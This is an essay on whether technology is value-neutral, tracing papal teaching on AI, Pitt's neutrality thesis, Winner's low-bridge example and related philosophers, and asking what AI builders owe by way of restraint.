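# Is technology neutral, and must the builders of AI hold it back?

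## What is meant by saying that technology is never neutral?

Philosophers of technology have long debated whether technology is neutral. Some hold that a tool is neither good nor bad in itself, so praise and blame belong only to people and what they do with it (the value-neutrality thesis). Others hold that some or all technologies carry values before anyone decides how to use them. The answer affects what people can ask of builders, since the maker of a neutral tool can more easily say that customers are responsible for how they use it.

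In *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on artificial intelligence, Pope Leo XIV writes that technology is never neutral. In his view, it gets its character from the people who "devise, finance, regulate and use it" (paragraph 9). He signed the letter on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical that gave rise to modern Catholic social teaching, according to a Vatican press notice of 25 May, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

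Just before that sentence, Pope Leo XIV retells two biblical stories about building. At Babel, people with "a single language, a single technology, a single direction" raise a tower to make a name for themselves, and end up scattered. In Jerusalem, Nehemiah, a Jew in the service of the Persian king, inspects the ruined walls in silence, then calls the families together and gives each of them a stretch to rebuild. Leo cares about who builds, how they decide and what they are building for. He does not object to building itself, and in paragraph 4 he credits technology with great improvements in human life and declines to treat it as a hostile force.

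Paragraph 104 applies the idea to what a single tool measures, ignores and optimises, which is easier to check than the general claim. A program that sorts job applications might measure years of experience, ignore the reason for a gap in employment, and optimise how quickly a vacancy closes. Somebody chose each of those settings or left a default in place.

### Four claims in one phrase

People who say that technology is not neutral may be making any of four claims, and an argument that supports one may not support the others. Take a wristband that counts steps, shows a running total, buzzes when the wearer reaches 10,000, and sends the total to a phone.

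Someone who calls the band non-neutral may mean that it contains a value. On this view, the target and the buzz make "more walking is better" part of the band itself, even while it lies unsold in its box. Philosophers argue most about this claim. It concerns the artefact (a thing people make for a purpose, including software), not the manufacturer's motives or the results. The manufacturer may have wanted only to sell wristbands, and the buyer may leave the band in a drawer.

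Someone making a more modest claim may mean only that the design favours some uses over others. The wearer of a fitness band can check a walk at a glance, while recording a swim takes effort, if the band allows it at all. Philosophers use the word "affordance" for an action that an object makes possible or easy for a particular user. Favouring walking in this way is not obviously the same as judging it to be good, since a smooth path through a wood also favours walking, even if nobody laid it.

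A technology's effects may also fall unequally. Suppose an insurer gives a discount to customers whose fitness bands record an average of 8,000 steps a day. An office worker who lives beside a park gets the discount. A wheelchair user, whose movements the band may not register, pays the full price. The sensor and the insurer's rule together cause the inequality. Most of it would disappear if the insurer dropped the rule, so a defender of neutrality can admit the harm and blame the insurer.

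Finally, the band may change what people want. The wearer bought it to feel fitter, but after some months she is walking round the kitchen at half past eleven at night because she is three hundred steps short of her daily target and wants to reach it. This fits poorly with the view that people choose tools to serve purposes they already have, because here the tool has helped to shape the purpose.

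A defender of neutrality can accept most of this: designs make some things easier, effects differ from person to person, and habits alter desires. These are facts about causes, and accepting them does not require saying that a strip of plastic and silicon contains a value. Likewise, evidence that an AI system treats one group worse than another does not by itself settle whether the system contains a value. It may still give the builder a reason to change the design. If the manufacturer could foresee that wheelchair users would score nothing, it had a reason to change the sensor, whether or not the device contained a value.

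The word "never" also makes the claim universal, so a single neutral artefact, perhaps a plain nail, would refute it. Drawing conclusions about AI requires only the narrower claim that AI systems are not neutral. "Not neutral" does not mean "bad" either, since a seat belt, if it carries a value, presumably carries a good one.

### Where the wording comes from

Leo inherited the phrase from Pope Francis (2015). In *Laudato Si*, an encyclical on the environment, Francis twice denied that technology is neutral, giving a different reason each time. In paragraph 107 he wrote that technological products "create a framework which ends up conditioning lifestyles" and shape social possibilities to suit certain powerful groups. This reason concerns altered desires and unequal effects. In paragraph 114 his reason was that various intentions and possibilities are in play from the beginning of a technical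 process to its end. Here he emphasized the people involved, as Leo does. Neither reason requires that objects themselves contain values.

Both passages belong to Pope Francis's account of the "technocratic paradigm", a habit of mind that treats the world as formless material to be mastered and every increase in power as progress. In economic life, he added, businesses with this mindset accept each technical advance for the sake of profit without considering the possible harm. Francis is criticizing a way of thinking, so a person could agree with him and still believe that every device is neutral. Pope Leo XIV uses the phrase in the opening heading of his third chapter, "The technocratic paradigm and digital power". In paragraph 5 he repeats Francis's warning that technical knowledge gives dominance to those who have the money to use it. He adds that states once largely guided innovation,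 but the main drivers now are private and often transnational companies, some with more resources than many governments.

Pope Francis wrote that the risks of genetically modified crops do not always come from the techniques themselves and may come from improper or excessive application, a point that a defender of neutrality could also make. He granted that there is no conclusive proof that the crops harm human health. But he noted that in many places productive land had passed to a few owners after the crops arrived, and that infertile seed would force farmers to buy from larger producers. The loss of land is an unequal effect that different ownership laws might have prevented. The dependence created by infertile seed is a property of the seed itself, whatever the farmer decides to do with it.

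*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's doctrinal note on AI, appeared in 2025, between the two encyclicals, and Leo cites it in paragraph 104. Its paragraph 40 reads as though technology were neutral: people can direct AI, like any human product, to good or bad ends, and a moral judgement of it must consider how they do so. Paragraph 41 adds that technological products "reflect the worldview of their developers, owners, users, and regulators". A footnote quotes Francis's 2024 speech to the G7 leaders, in which he called technology "an arrangement of power" that lets certain people do certain things and stops others from doing different ones. In that speech he attributed the worldview in a technology to its inventors and developers. *Antiqua et Nova* added owners, users and regulators, and Leo now names those who finance it.

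The drawback of Leo's longer list is that it includes users. If users help give a technology its character, some of that character arrives after the technology is sold, and values that arrive with use are not evidence that it had any beforehand. Leo's sentence therefore combines a claim about artefacts with a claim about everything people do with them. Someone who thinks that only use matters already agrees with the last item on his list.

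### Why this is not determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can do little to redirect or stop it. People often confuse it with non-neutrality, and Pope Francis comes close to doing so. In paragraph 108 he calls it "inconceivable" nowadays to use technology as a mere instrument, and he writes of its "ironclad logic". Yet in paragraph 112 he writes that "we have the freedom needed to limit and direct technology", and gives the modest example of cooperatives of small producers that adopt less polluting methods. The two passages are consistent if paragraph 108 describes a strong pressure that people can still resist.

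Non-neutrality and determinism explain the same wristband differently. On the first view, the band counts steps because somebody chose steps, and the company could have counted minutes of any kind of movement, including swimming and using a wheelchair. A determinist replies that once motion sensors became cheap, some company was bound to sell a step counter and buyers were bound to want it, so its designers' opinions made little difference. Mild versions of the two views are compatible, since activity trackers may have been coming anyway while their details remained open. But strong determinism implies that nobody is responsible for the shape of a technology or able to hold it back, so anyone who wants developers to show restraint has to reject it.

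### How people make and release an AI model

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. They collect a huge amount of text and other material and have the model predict the next fragment of it. After each batch of guesses, a program adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guesses. Over many repetitions the model gains its capabilities, meaning what it is able to do, regardless of what people use it for. Developers then train it further. People or other models score its answers, or a program checks whether it has completed a task, and the numbers are adjusted again towards higher scores. Much of alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour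 match what its developers or society intend, happens at this stage.

After testing, the company deploys the model in its own product or rents access to other businesses. It decides what standing instructions to give the model, which requests to block, who may use it and what to charge.

Leo's four verbs fit this process fairly well. Those who devise the model are the researchers and engineers of a frontier developer (a company that trains some of the most capable models of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) and the people it pays to score answers. Investors, parent companies and paying customers finance it. Legislatures, government agencies and courts regulate it. Its users include schools, offices, armies and private individuals, as well as firms that build the model into their own products and so also help devise it.

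The questions in paragraph 104 also have direct counterparts in AI training. The scoring scheme determines what training measures, and training cannot reward anything the data and the scores leave out. Engineers themselves call the procedure that adjusts the model's numbers "optimisation".

The wristband comparison only partly applies to AI, because the wristband's maker set the target of 10,000 steps by hand, whereas the developers of an AI model set up a process and find out afterwards what it has produced. The Vatican note of 2025 acknowledges in paragraph 45 that people assign the goals but a system may pursue them in ways that humans cannot reconstruct. An AI product's behaviour can therefore differ from what its makers value without anyone having chosen this.

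### The argument for restraint

Some who reject neutrality go on to make a demand of the companies. They ask for restraint, a decision not to build or deploy something one could, or to do so later or more slowly. Step by step the argument runs:

1. Technology carries the values of those who make it.
2. The makers of a technology therefore answer for what it becomes.
3. Where safeguards lag behind a technology's power, the responsible choice is to hold back.
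4. The makers of AI are able to hold back.
5. So, where the safeguards on AI lag behind its power, its makers must hold back.

The "therefore" in the second step is weaker than it looks. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife to a man shouting threats is responsible for the sale even if knives are neutral, so we can assign responsibility without first deciding whether objects carry values. Conversely, a company may pass on a prejudice that no one on its staff noticed, and blame then depends on whether they should have looked for it. It also doesn't follow that only makers are responsible. The Vatican note holds that responsibility starts with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee AI systems, and that users share it.

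The argument depends mostly on its third step, which owes little to any claim about values in artefacts. This step resembles Pope Francis's complaint, in paragraph 105 of his encyclical, that immense technological development had come without a matching development in "human responsibility, values and conscience". It justifies an unconditional demand on AI companies only if the safeguards on AI do in fact lag behind its power, which only evidence about AI can establish. One must also judge that holding back does less harm than going on. Delaying a medicine, for example, harms people too, and Francis wrote in paragraph 131 that nobody should prevent people with a gift for science and technology from using it in the service of others. He then immediately called for continued rethinking of the ethical limits of such work.

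The fourth step is there because it makes little sense to demand that people do what they cannot. A company may be free to delay its own model but unable to delay AI in general if its rivals carry on.

A reader could therefore reject the first step, regarding every AI model as a neutral instrument, and still accept the conclusion, reasoning that powerful instruments need safeguards. It is also possible to accept the first step but deny that it implies anything about speed.

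Pope Leo XIV makes only part of the argument. In paragraph 106 he speaks of a slower pace in adopting AI. A hospital that waits a year before letting a model read its scans slows adoption without slowing the laboratory that trains the model. Slower adoption might reduce the revenue that pays for the next model, and so may eventually slow development, but that is an inference from the paragraph and not something Leo asks for. In paragraph 111 he asks developers to take care over the values they embed, and in paragraph 5 he calls for regulation capable of "curbing the distorting effects of technological power". He does not tell companies in these passages to stop improving their models.

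The older encyclical is more direct. In paragraph 114, Pope Francis wrote that nobody was suggesting a return to the Stone Age, but that "we do need to slow down and look at reality in a different way". He was asking for a "cultural revolution", though, and by "we" he meant humanity at large, not a handful of firms. The demand that frontier developers hold back their own models therefore goes further than either pope's words, and those who make it have to defend the third and fourth steps themselves. A developer could take all the care that paragraph 111 asks for and still train its next model as fast as its computers allow.

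## Why do some philosophers hold that technology is neutral?

People who believe that technology is neutral reject the first step of the argument for restraint. Engineers and scientists often hold this view, according to *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* (Costa and Andrade, 2024). Many other people know it from the slogan "guns don't kill people; people kill people", which Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, adapted for the title of his 2014 chapter "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Costa and Andrade reject his conclusion but call the chapter the most coherent defence of neutrality they know.

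### Pitt's case

Pitt distinguishes a strong version of the value-neutrality thesis from a weaker one. The strong version is that artefacts have no values in them. The weaker version, which he develops more fully, is that so many human values go into any artefact that we learn nothing significant by calling it value-laden. He refuses to define "value" in a way that excludes artefacts from the start, since he would then "win by default".

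He defines a value as "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" by a person or group, which motivates them to act. Neutrality follows quickly:

1. A value is an endorsement that moves someone to act.
2. Only a being with a mind can endorse anything or have a motive.
3. Guns, roads and programs have no minds.
4. So only people have values, and artefacts have none.

Costa and Andrade reply that Pitt has broken his own rule, because if values are motives, no artefact could have one. They also call the definition circular, because to prefer something is already to value it. The charge of circularity is weaker, since we can often tell what a person prefers by watching what she chooses, without first deciding what is valuable. But the broken rule is a real problem. Most opponents of neutrality think a gun can embody a value without wanting anything, much as a letter of resignation can express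 its writer's anger although the paper feels nothing. Pitt would have to show that only something with values of its own can embody one, and his definition doesn't show this.

The third premise is easier to defend for guns and roads than for AI. In a 2017 piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, the philosopher John Danaher said that technology with preferences of its own would be an obvious exception to neutrality. He thought AI was close to having them but did not yet. Pitt was writing about roads, a stadium and a fighter jet, and his premise needs a new defence for artefacts that can plan and carry out tasks.

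Pitt's main argument doesn't depend on minds. It concerns the number of people involved:

1. Making an artefact takes many decisions by many people.
2. Each decision reflects the values of whoever makes it.
3. Users and onlookers then value the finished object for reasons of their own.
4. These values are numerous, and some contradict others.
5. Any choice of one of them as the artefact's own value is arbitrary.
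6. So the claim that an artefact embodies a value says nothing significant.

Pitt's example is his university's football stadium. The president values it because a winning team brings prestige. The players hope it will lead to professional careers, and some critics think it has no place at an educational institution. Pitt asks which of these values the stadium embodies. He makes the same point about the F-16 fighter jet, which one person can admire as a piece of engineering while hating the wars it was built for.

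Costa and Andrade answer that Pitt has confused people's motives with an artefact's function. Someone may throw a chair in a fight, or pull it out for a guest in order to flirt, but a chair is still for sitting on. Likewise, the stadium is for playing football in front of a crowd, whatever the president hopes to gain from it. Their example that is hardest for Pitt to answer comes from the philosopher Eric Katz, who described how the designers of the Nazi gas chambers and crematoria arranged them to make killing efficient and secret. Singling out that purpose from the builders' private motives is not arbitrary.

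This defeats the argument as a claim about all artefacts. It is less effective when the argument is applied only to things with no single function, such as a general-purpose AI model, which one customer uses to draft contracts and another to write bedtime stories. Pitt's question also applies to Pope Leo XIV's list of those who give a technology its character. Investors may want a return, regulators safety, and a pupil a finished essay. Anyone who says that AI carries "the values" of all these people needs to say which values, and which features of the system they affect.

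Pitt's best-known challenge concerns Robert Moses, who ran Long Island's state parks. In a story that the political theorist Langdon Winner made famous, Moses had roads built so as to obstruct buses and keep poor and black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Pitt is willing to grant that Moses had this aim. He then imagines the drawing of an overpass and writes: "Please point to the place where we see the value". The argument runs:

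1. Whatever is really in an object has properties by which we can find it.
2. When we examine the road or its drawings, we find bricks, stone and pavement, but nothing that we can identify as a value.
3. If we insist that the value is there but cannot be located, we are speaking in metaphor.
4. So the value was in Moses's mind, and the road has none.

Pitt anticipates the reply that values in artefacts may be like goodness as the philosopher G. E. Moore understood it, real but not reducible to any natural property. Pitt answers that we still couldn't say where in the object these values are, and that they would no longer be Moses's values or any human being's. They would be a new kind of "technological" value that itself needs explaining.

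The weak point is the first premise, which would rule out too much. A dollar bill is worth a dollar because of how people treat it, and this is a fact even though a chemist analysing the bill would find only fibres and ink. Costa and Andrade similarly argue that Pitt assumes a moral property must be like weight or shape, whereas a moral judgement might be true because of what an object is for. Other critics, including Boaz Miller and Sybren Heyndels, try to meet Pitt's challenge by arguing that observers can identify values in artefacts.

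Still, Pitt's example counts against the simple view that the value a technology embodies is just its designer's intention. Suppose an official designed a low bridge to keep buses out, and an engineer designed an identical one because money was short. On this view, the two bridges would embody different values despite being physically the same. Anyone who finds this odd has to look for the value elsewhere, perhaps in how the bridge affects traffic.

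Pitt ends by questioning his opponents' motives. He suspects that some blame objects to escape blame themselves, and that others have an ideological hostility to large organisations that amounts to conspiracy theory. Even if he is right, this wouldn't show that technology is neutral, since people can believe true things for bad reasons. Costa and Andrade add that no court would accept "the machine gun made me do it" as a defence. But people who criticise a design usually want to hold the designer responsible as well as the user.

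### A weaker thesis

Some neutralists concede more than Pitt does. *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?* (Peterson and Spahn, 2010) responds to the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who holds that moral agency is spread across people and artefacts. Verbeek's examples include a thermal camera, which shows its user heat loss but hides the colour of the front door, and the revolving door, which was designed to keep out the wind but also kept out wheelchairs. Peterson and Spahn accept that objects have such effects but deny that the objects are active. A path through an Alpine valley also guides walkers, and nobody thinks it has intentions. In their view, the active party is "the designer or inventor who decides to produce or sell" the artefact.

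Peterson and Spahn also reject Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers's more moderate view that an artefact matters morally because it changes which actions are open to people and how attractive those actions are. They ask us to imagine a source of safe, clean and plentiful energy that we know nobody will ever use. They argue that Illies and Meijers would have to call its invention an improvement, even though nothing has got better. They add that nature changes people's options as well. A carbon-fibre yacht helps a sailor going from Syracuse to Athens, but a storm or a new volcanic island may affect the voyage just as much.

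Peterson and Spahn's own proposal, the Weak Neutrality Thesis, holds that artefacts are never moral agents and are never responsible for their effects, but can change the moral evaluation of an action. To show how an artefact can do this, they describe a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase, intending to set off a small atomic bomb in a city. Ten million people die if the bomb is there, and nobody is hurt if the suitcase is empty. The terrorist's movement and intention are the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the suitcase contains the bomb. Anyone who gives consequences even a little moral weight must therefore judge the two acts differently because of an artefact.

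The objections to Pitt don't defeat this version of neutrality, because it doesn't depend on a definition of value or on anyone's failure to find one in an overpass. But this is partly because it rules out very little. A person can accept it and also believe that designs favour some uses, harm some groups more than others and change what people want. Even Peterson and Spahn's comparison with storms leaves builders open to criticism, because an artefact, unlike a storm, has a designer who can be asked for a different design, and Peterson and Spahn themselves describe that designer as active.

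### The argument from dual use

Most people who call technology neutral do so because one tool can serve opposite ends. The mathematician Hannah Fry wrote in 2018 that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself, and gave the example of GPS, which began as a system for launching nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. Costa and Andrade, who do not consider technology neutral, note that people use mobile phones both to call paramedics and to plan bank robberies. Similarly, an AI model's ability to find flaws in a program is as useful to someone who wants to exploit them as to someone who wants to repair them.

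As an argument it goes like this:

1. The same artefact, unchanged, produces good results in some hands and bad results in others.
2. Something that stays the same cannot explain a difference in results.
3. So the users explain the difference.
4. So goodness and badness belong to users and never to artefacts.

The conclusion in the third line holds as long as we compare two people with the same tool. The fourth line doesn't follow, because we can also keep the person the same and change the tool. In Peterson and Spahn's suitcase example, the same terrorist presses the same button, and whether ten million people die depends on what is inside the suitcase. Derrac's blog post *Technical tools are neutral, take this knife for example* uses the neutralist's favourite example to compare a round butter knife with a sharp hunting knife. An angry man can do far more harm with the hunting knife. Both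 knives can butter bread, but they are not equally suited to buttering and stabbing.

Dual use shows that a tool seldom determines the outcome of its use, which is a fair reply to anyone who calls a general-purpose technology simply evil. The argument is weaker for tools with fewer uses. It applies to a telephone, which serves almost any purpose that involves talking, but not to a gas chamber, whose only purpose is to kill.

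Another problem is that bad results don't always come from bad users. The philosopher David Morrow, whose argument Danaher examines in the IEET article, defines neutrality as the claim that an invention can have bad consequences only when people have vicious preferences or when decent people act in ignorance. But inventions also change what people choose by making some options easier. Morrow imagines a woman who lives three hours from New York and settles for her local theatre. When a fast train cuts the outing to Broadway from nine hours to five, she goes there instead, though her tastes and character haven't changed.

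The same mechanism can do serious damage when many people respond to it at once. Industrial equipment makes it easy to empty a sea of fish, which is difficult with a rod and line. Each crew has a reason to take more than its share, even though all of them will suffer if the stock collapses. Morrow argues that none of these crews need be vicious. They want to earn a living, and the equipment has made it easier to do something that is harmful only when many crews do it.

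Danaher is partly persuaded. He doubts that we can excuse a fisherman who knows that the stock is collapsing and what his own catch contributes to it. He also points out that if technology can tilt people towards harm, it can also tilt them towards good, for instance when cheap monitoring makes a fishing quota enforceable. A neutralist can accept his first point and blame the fisherman who knows. That defence is weaker when individuals cannot see the pattern, or when resisting it would be too much to ask of them.

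### Neutrality about AI in 2026

Present-day defenders of the view tend to argue from politics and rarely ask what a value is. In her short essay *Technology does not contain its politics* (29 August 2026), the writer and speaker Luise Freese objects to the question of whether AI will bring utopia or dystopia. She argues that AI contains no political system. The same capability could support a society in which people work less and knowledge is open to everyone, or one in which a few companies own most of the productive infrastructure and everyone else rents access. The outcome depends on who owns and governs the technology, who can inspect or refuse it, and who receives the gains. She calls these political questions and says they get much less attention than the abilities of the newest model.

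This is hard to fault as a claim about capabilities. The ability to summarise a thousand pages favours no party. The claim also usefully corrects people on both sides who write as though the machines alone will decide what happens. But people use capabilities through particular products with particular settings, and some of Freese's own questions are partly about design. Who can inspect a model depends on the law, but also on whether the developer has published its parameters and whether anyone can interpret them. In her darker future, surveillance is cheap. Laws can forbid it, but limiting it by law is harder than it was when watching a person required a team of detectives. A capability may therefore make one political system easier to run, though it doesn't determine which system a society has.

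*Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier on Security, 13 August 2026), a post on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, makes a related argument without calling the technology neutral. It recommends separating the social side of AI from the technological side when designing reforms. It proposes that companies pay for the energy they use and the environmental damage they do, that governments tax and redistribute profits, and that regulators enforce competition law. These reforms are not specific to AI, and a neutralist could support all of them, as could someone who thinks every chatbot is thoroughly shaped by its maker's values.

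The optimistic version of this view, in a 2026 article from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, is that AI's fate and meaning will come from "the uses that humans design". This wording supports neutrality less than it seems to, because developers often design those uses.

Among the replies to *Magnifica Humanitas*, a review published in May 2026 by The Libertarian Catholic, a small blog, comes closest to plain neutrality. The reviewer places the problem with AI in the soul of the person who uses it, and prefers the formation of conscience to regulation. But the reviewer also condemns platforms designed to exploit users' psychological weaknesses, and calls the dependency they engineer a fraud. These views are compatible only if the problem can also lie in the designers' souls. *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, an economist's article in Social Europe, welcomes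 Leo's sentence that technology is never neutral, but also describes its outcomes as "matters of choice, not fate". So both neutralists and their opponents can believe that people can still steer AI.

Pitt applied his view to AI in a 2023 essay, "Value-Free Technology?". He traced the trouble that some facial recognition programs had identifying black people to the programmers and to the instructions and data they supplied. Costa and Andrade object that a system can be unfair even if nobody who worked on it was prejudiced. If they are right, Pitt can still say that the program holds no opinion about race, but he can no longer trace every fault in it to somebody's attitudes. He would have to attribute the other faults to carelessness, or accept that nobody is to blame for some of them.

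### What a neutralist can ask of builders

Danaher writes in the IEET article that the neutrality view gives "great succour to inventors and engineers", because it seems to absolve them of responsibility for the harm their creations do and to support leaving innovation unrestricted.

Even if technology is neutral, people who supply it can be responsible for how it is used. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man shouting threats is responsible for selling it to him, whether or not knives are neutral. When Peterson and Spahn discuss the suicide bombing of the Moscow metro in March 2010, they refuse to blame the bomb but assign some responsibility to the people who helped the bomber. They add that a few people might even blame Alfred Nobel, whose chemical invention is used in many bombs. But Nobel died more than a century before the attack, so he differs greatly from helpers who knew the plan,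 both in what he knew and in how close he was to the act. A neutralist can use both tests to assign responsibility. If people are what matter, a seller has even more reason to check who is buying.

AI developers usually fall somewhere between the accomplice and the chemist. Suppose a company has a hundred million users and one in a million wants help with a mass poisoning. The company cannot name these hundred people, but it can be confident that they exist and can decide whether the model will answer them. A neutralist who blames the shopkeeper has grounds to blame a company that ignores this risk.

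Builders bear more of the responsibility in the overfishing cases. When millions of well-meaning users together cause a harm that none of them can see, a neutralist may find no user to blame. But a company that records how all of them use its product may be the only party able to see the pattern, and if it sees the harm and doesn't change the design, the neutralist can hold the company responsible.

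## How could an object carry a value?

Joseph Pitt asked his opponents to point to the value in a drawing of an overpass. To answer him, they have to say what an artefact must be like to have an embodied value, meaning a value that belongs to the artefact itself, as distinct from what its designer intended or what its use causes. Listing harmful objects isn't enough, because Pitt can admit the harm and blame the people involved. Philosophers have proposed several conditions for having an embodied value, and an object can meet some of them and fail others.

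### Winner's two claims

Pitt took his overpass example from Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts have Politics?* (1980), which Winner later reprinted in his book *The Whale and the Reactor*. In the preface to the book's 2020 edition, Winner recalls that many social scientists at first dismissed the question as absurd. They saw no reason to look for politics in material things when there were class struggles, parties and elections to study. Winner grants in the essay that the social system around a technology matters a great deal, but he also makes two claims about the things themselves.

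One way an object could carry a value is that its design can settle a dispute in a community. Someone who builds a wall across a footpath settles who may walk there, and later passers-by may never learn that anyone disagreed. On this view, an artefact is political if its design gives some people their way over others.

Winner also claims that some technologies require a particular form of authority, or at least fit one much better than others. The requirement may concern how people run the technology or how they organise the society around it. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), reads him as holding that people cannot choose nuclear plants and also preserve democratic forms of life. A reactor plausibly needs a trained staff who follow orders, but the claim about society is doubtful, since France has generated most of its electricity from nuclear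 power for decades and has held free elections throughout.

### The low bridges

Winner's best-known example, Robert Moses's supposed plan to keep poor and black New Yorkers from the beaches, illustrates the first claim. About two hundred overpasses cross the parkways Moses built on Long Island, and many are too low for an ordinary bus. If Winner is right, Moses specified the height himself, and nobody had to turn these people away from Jones Beach, his showpiece park, because their buses could not get there.

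Winner found the story in Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*. Joerges traced Caro's account to two conversations. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses and recalled the instruction to build the bridges low. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had noticed a low bridge while driving and measured the next one, which was eleven feet high at the kerb. Joerges found no earlier source for the motive.

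Joerges also doubts that the bridges kept black New Yorkers away from the coast. Parks authorities across the United States banned buses and lorries from their parkways, with one exception near Washington, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses however high the bridges were. Higher bridges would also have cost much more. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways, so black New Yorkers could reach the coast by other routes. Jones Beach still remained white, which suggests that things other than the bridges kept them away. Joerges isn't defending Moses, whom he calls an "undemocratic scoundrel".

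Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, has since compared the heights of the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 on other parkways of the time. He found Moses's substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, so the usual parkway design doesn't fully explain their height. But in a passage that NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* quotes, Campanella says he thinks the ban on buses protected the look of the parkways and "had nothing to do with racial discrimination". An article from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites a 1937 timetable of daily buses from Flushing to Jones Beach. It adds that a barrier to buses would at that time have excluded mostly working-class whites.

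Campanella's measurements make Shapiro's story more credible than Joerges allowed. But the evidence for a racial motive is still largely what one engineer remembered decades later, and it is doubtful that the bridges kept many people from the beach.

Winner's general argument does not depend on them. The neutrality thesis is a claim about what artefacts can be, so even an imaginary counterexample would refute it, as Sybren Heyndels points out in *Technology and Neutrality* (2023). There are also real counterexamples. Many cities have benches with raised bars between the seats, which stop a homeless person from lying down whether or not a police officer comes by. Winner does lose his most striking evidence that ordinary-looking structures conceal a political plan, but he did not think such plans were the most important cases. More often, he wrote, "the technological deck has been stacked long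 in advance". He gave the example of a tomato-harvesting machine, developed at the University of California, which suited large farms. Thousands of small growers gave up tomatoes, though nobody had plotted against them.

Joerges draws the more radical conclusion that a structure gets its power from authorisation, meaning the rules about who owns it and who may use it, and only rarely and trivially from its shape. This fits the parkways, where the ban was the main thing keeping buses out, but not the bench, whose bars would still stop people from lying down if a council repealed every rule against sleeping outdoors.

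### Intended, embodied and realised value

The Dutch philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes give the most detailed account of how design could put a value into an object in their chapter "Can Technology Embody Values?", published in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). Kroes and Peter-Paul Verbeek edited the book, which also contains Pitt's defence of neutrality.

They concede that no artefact has a moral value that would stay the same whatever its relation to people. But they think this concession is uninteresting, because a lump of matter becomes an artefact only through its relation to people who make or use it for something. We also value some things for their own sake because of such relations. A woman may treasure her mother's wedding ring although an identical ring in a shop window means nothing to her. So van de Poel and Kroes ask whether an artefact's design can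 give it a value of this relational kind. They answer that it can if:

- the designed properties of the artefact can achieve or contribute to the value in suitable circumstances, and
- the designers designed it for that value.

A sea dike meets both conditions. Engineers design dikes to legal safety standards, and it is hard to say what a dike is for without mentioning safety. An ordinary kitchen knife fails the second condition because its function is to cut, and any good or bad that results from the cutting is separate from that function. A hygrometer fails it too, because its function is to measure humidity, even though it can help a museum protect its paintings.

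The two conditions separate three kinds of value that people often confuse. The intended value is what the designers aimed at. The embodied value is what they aimed at and made the artefact capable of achieving. The realised value is what actually comes about in use. Suppose a company designs a pacemaker to save lives but does it so badly that the device is likely to kill the patient. The pacemaker has an intended value but no embodied value. In van de Poel and Kroes's view, a speed bump on a racing track still embodies road safety, even though the drivers treat it as a test of skill and it protects nobody.

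They accept Winner's story for the sake of argument and conclude that the overpasses embody racism. They add that if the bridges had been incapable of keeping black people from the beach, only Moses's intentions would deserve disapproval. The bridges could stop a bus, but if Joerges is right about the railway and the other roads, it is much less clear that they could keep people from the beach.

The condition about designers raises the problem of the two identical bridges again, because the one built to keep buses out would embody racism and the one built to save money would not. Van de Poel and Kroes can compare the bridges to the two rings. The comparison fits the disgust someone might feel on learning a bridge's history, but both bridges have the same effect on a passenger whose bus has to turn round.

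### Features with no other justification

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), the philosopher Boaz Miller suggests that an artefact embodies a value if it has a function that serves the value, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. He leaves the designer's intentions out of this test.

The furnaces in the Nazi death camps meet this test. Miller draws on Eric Katz's comparison of them with ordinary crematoria. The camp furnaces had no ornament and had extra chambers for speed. They also mixed the ashes of different people, since no mourners would collect them. Mass murder explains this combination of features, and it is hard to think of another explanation.

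In everyday cases people will argue about the last part of the test. A council may say that the bars on its benches are armrests that help older people stand up. One could assess that justification by checking whether the bars are at a useful height and whether the council also fits them in places where nobody sleeps outdoors. The parkway bridges probably fail the test, because the cost of higher bridges and the ban on buses are reasonable justifications for building low. Miller treats the bridges as a clear case because he, too, accepts Winner's story for the sake of argument. Failing the test doesn't make them neutral, because Miller offers it as one way of embodying a value, not the only way.

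Miller also answers Pitt's complaint that the idea of objects carrying values is trivial. Suppose an engineer is considering a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling. She has to decide how sure she must be that it is safe, and this depends on how much she cares about safety and about money. Pitt concludes that the ceiling reflects her values only in the way every human decision does. Miller replies that the ceiling will still be there after she has changed her mind or died. The New York subway has many staircases, few lifts and narrow platforms. To make it fully accessible, the city would have to dig up much of it and move water pipes and electric cables. The staircases remain even though the people who run the subway today may care a great deal about passengers in wheelchairs.

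Old software can be almost as hard to replace. In 2016, computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks still helped control the American nuclear arsenal. The programmers who wrote such systems have usually left, and their successors are afraid to delete lines of code whose purpose they don't know.

Laws and customs can also outlast the people who began them. Miller agrees, but thinks that large technical systems are especially hard to replace. This is plausible for a subway but less so for a phone app that its owner updates every week. Durability is therefore a stronger reason to say that a subway embodies values than to say that an app does.

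### What the thing is for

Heyndels, of KU Leuven, argues that Pitt is wrong to describe a road as bricks, stone and pavement. A physicist can report the mass and shape of a hammer, but we can't tell from those facts whether it is a good hammer or a broken one unless we also know what a hammer is for. In Heyndels's view, functions are part of what makes something an artefact, and researchers discover functions all the time. Biologists work out what an organ does, and historians work out why somebody built a wall. If some functions are morally good or bad, the same research can identify values.

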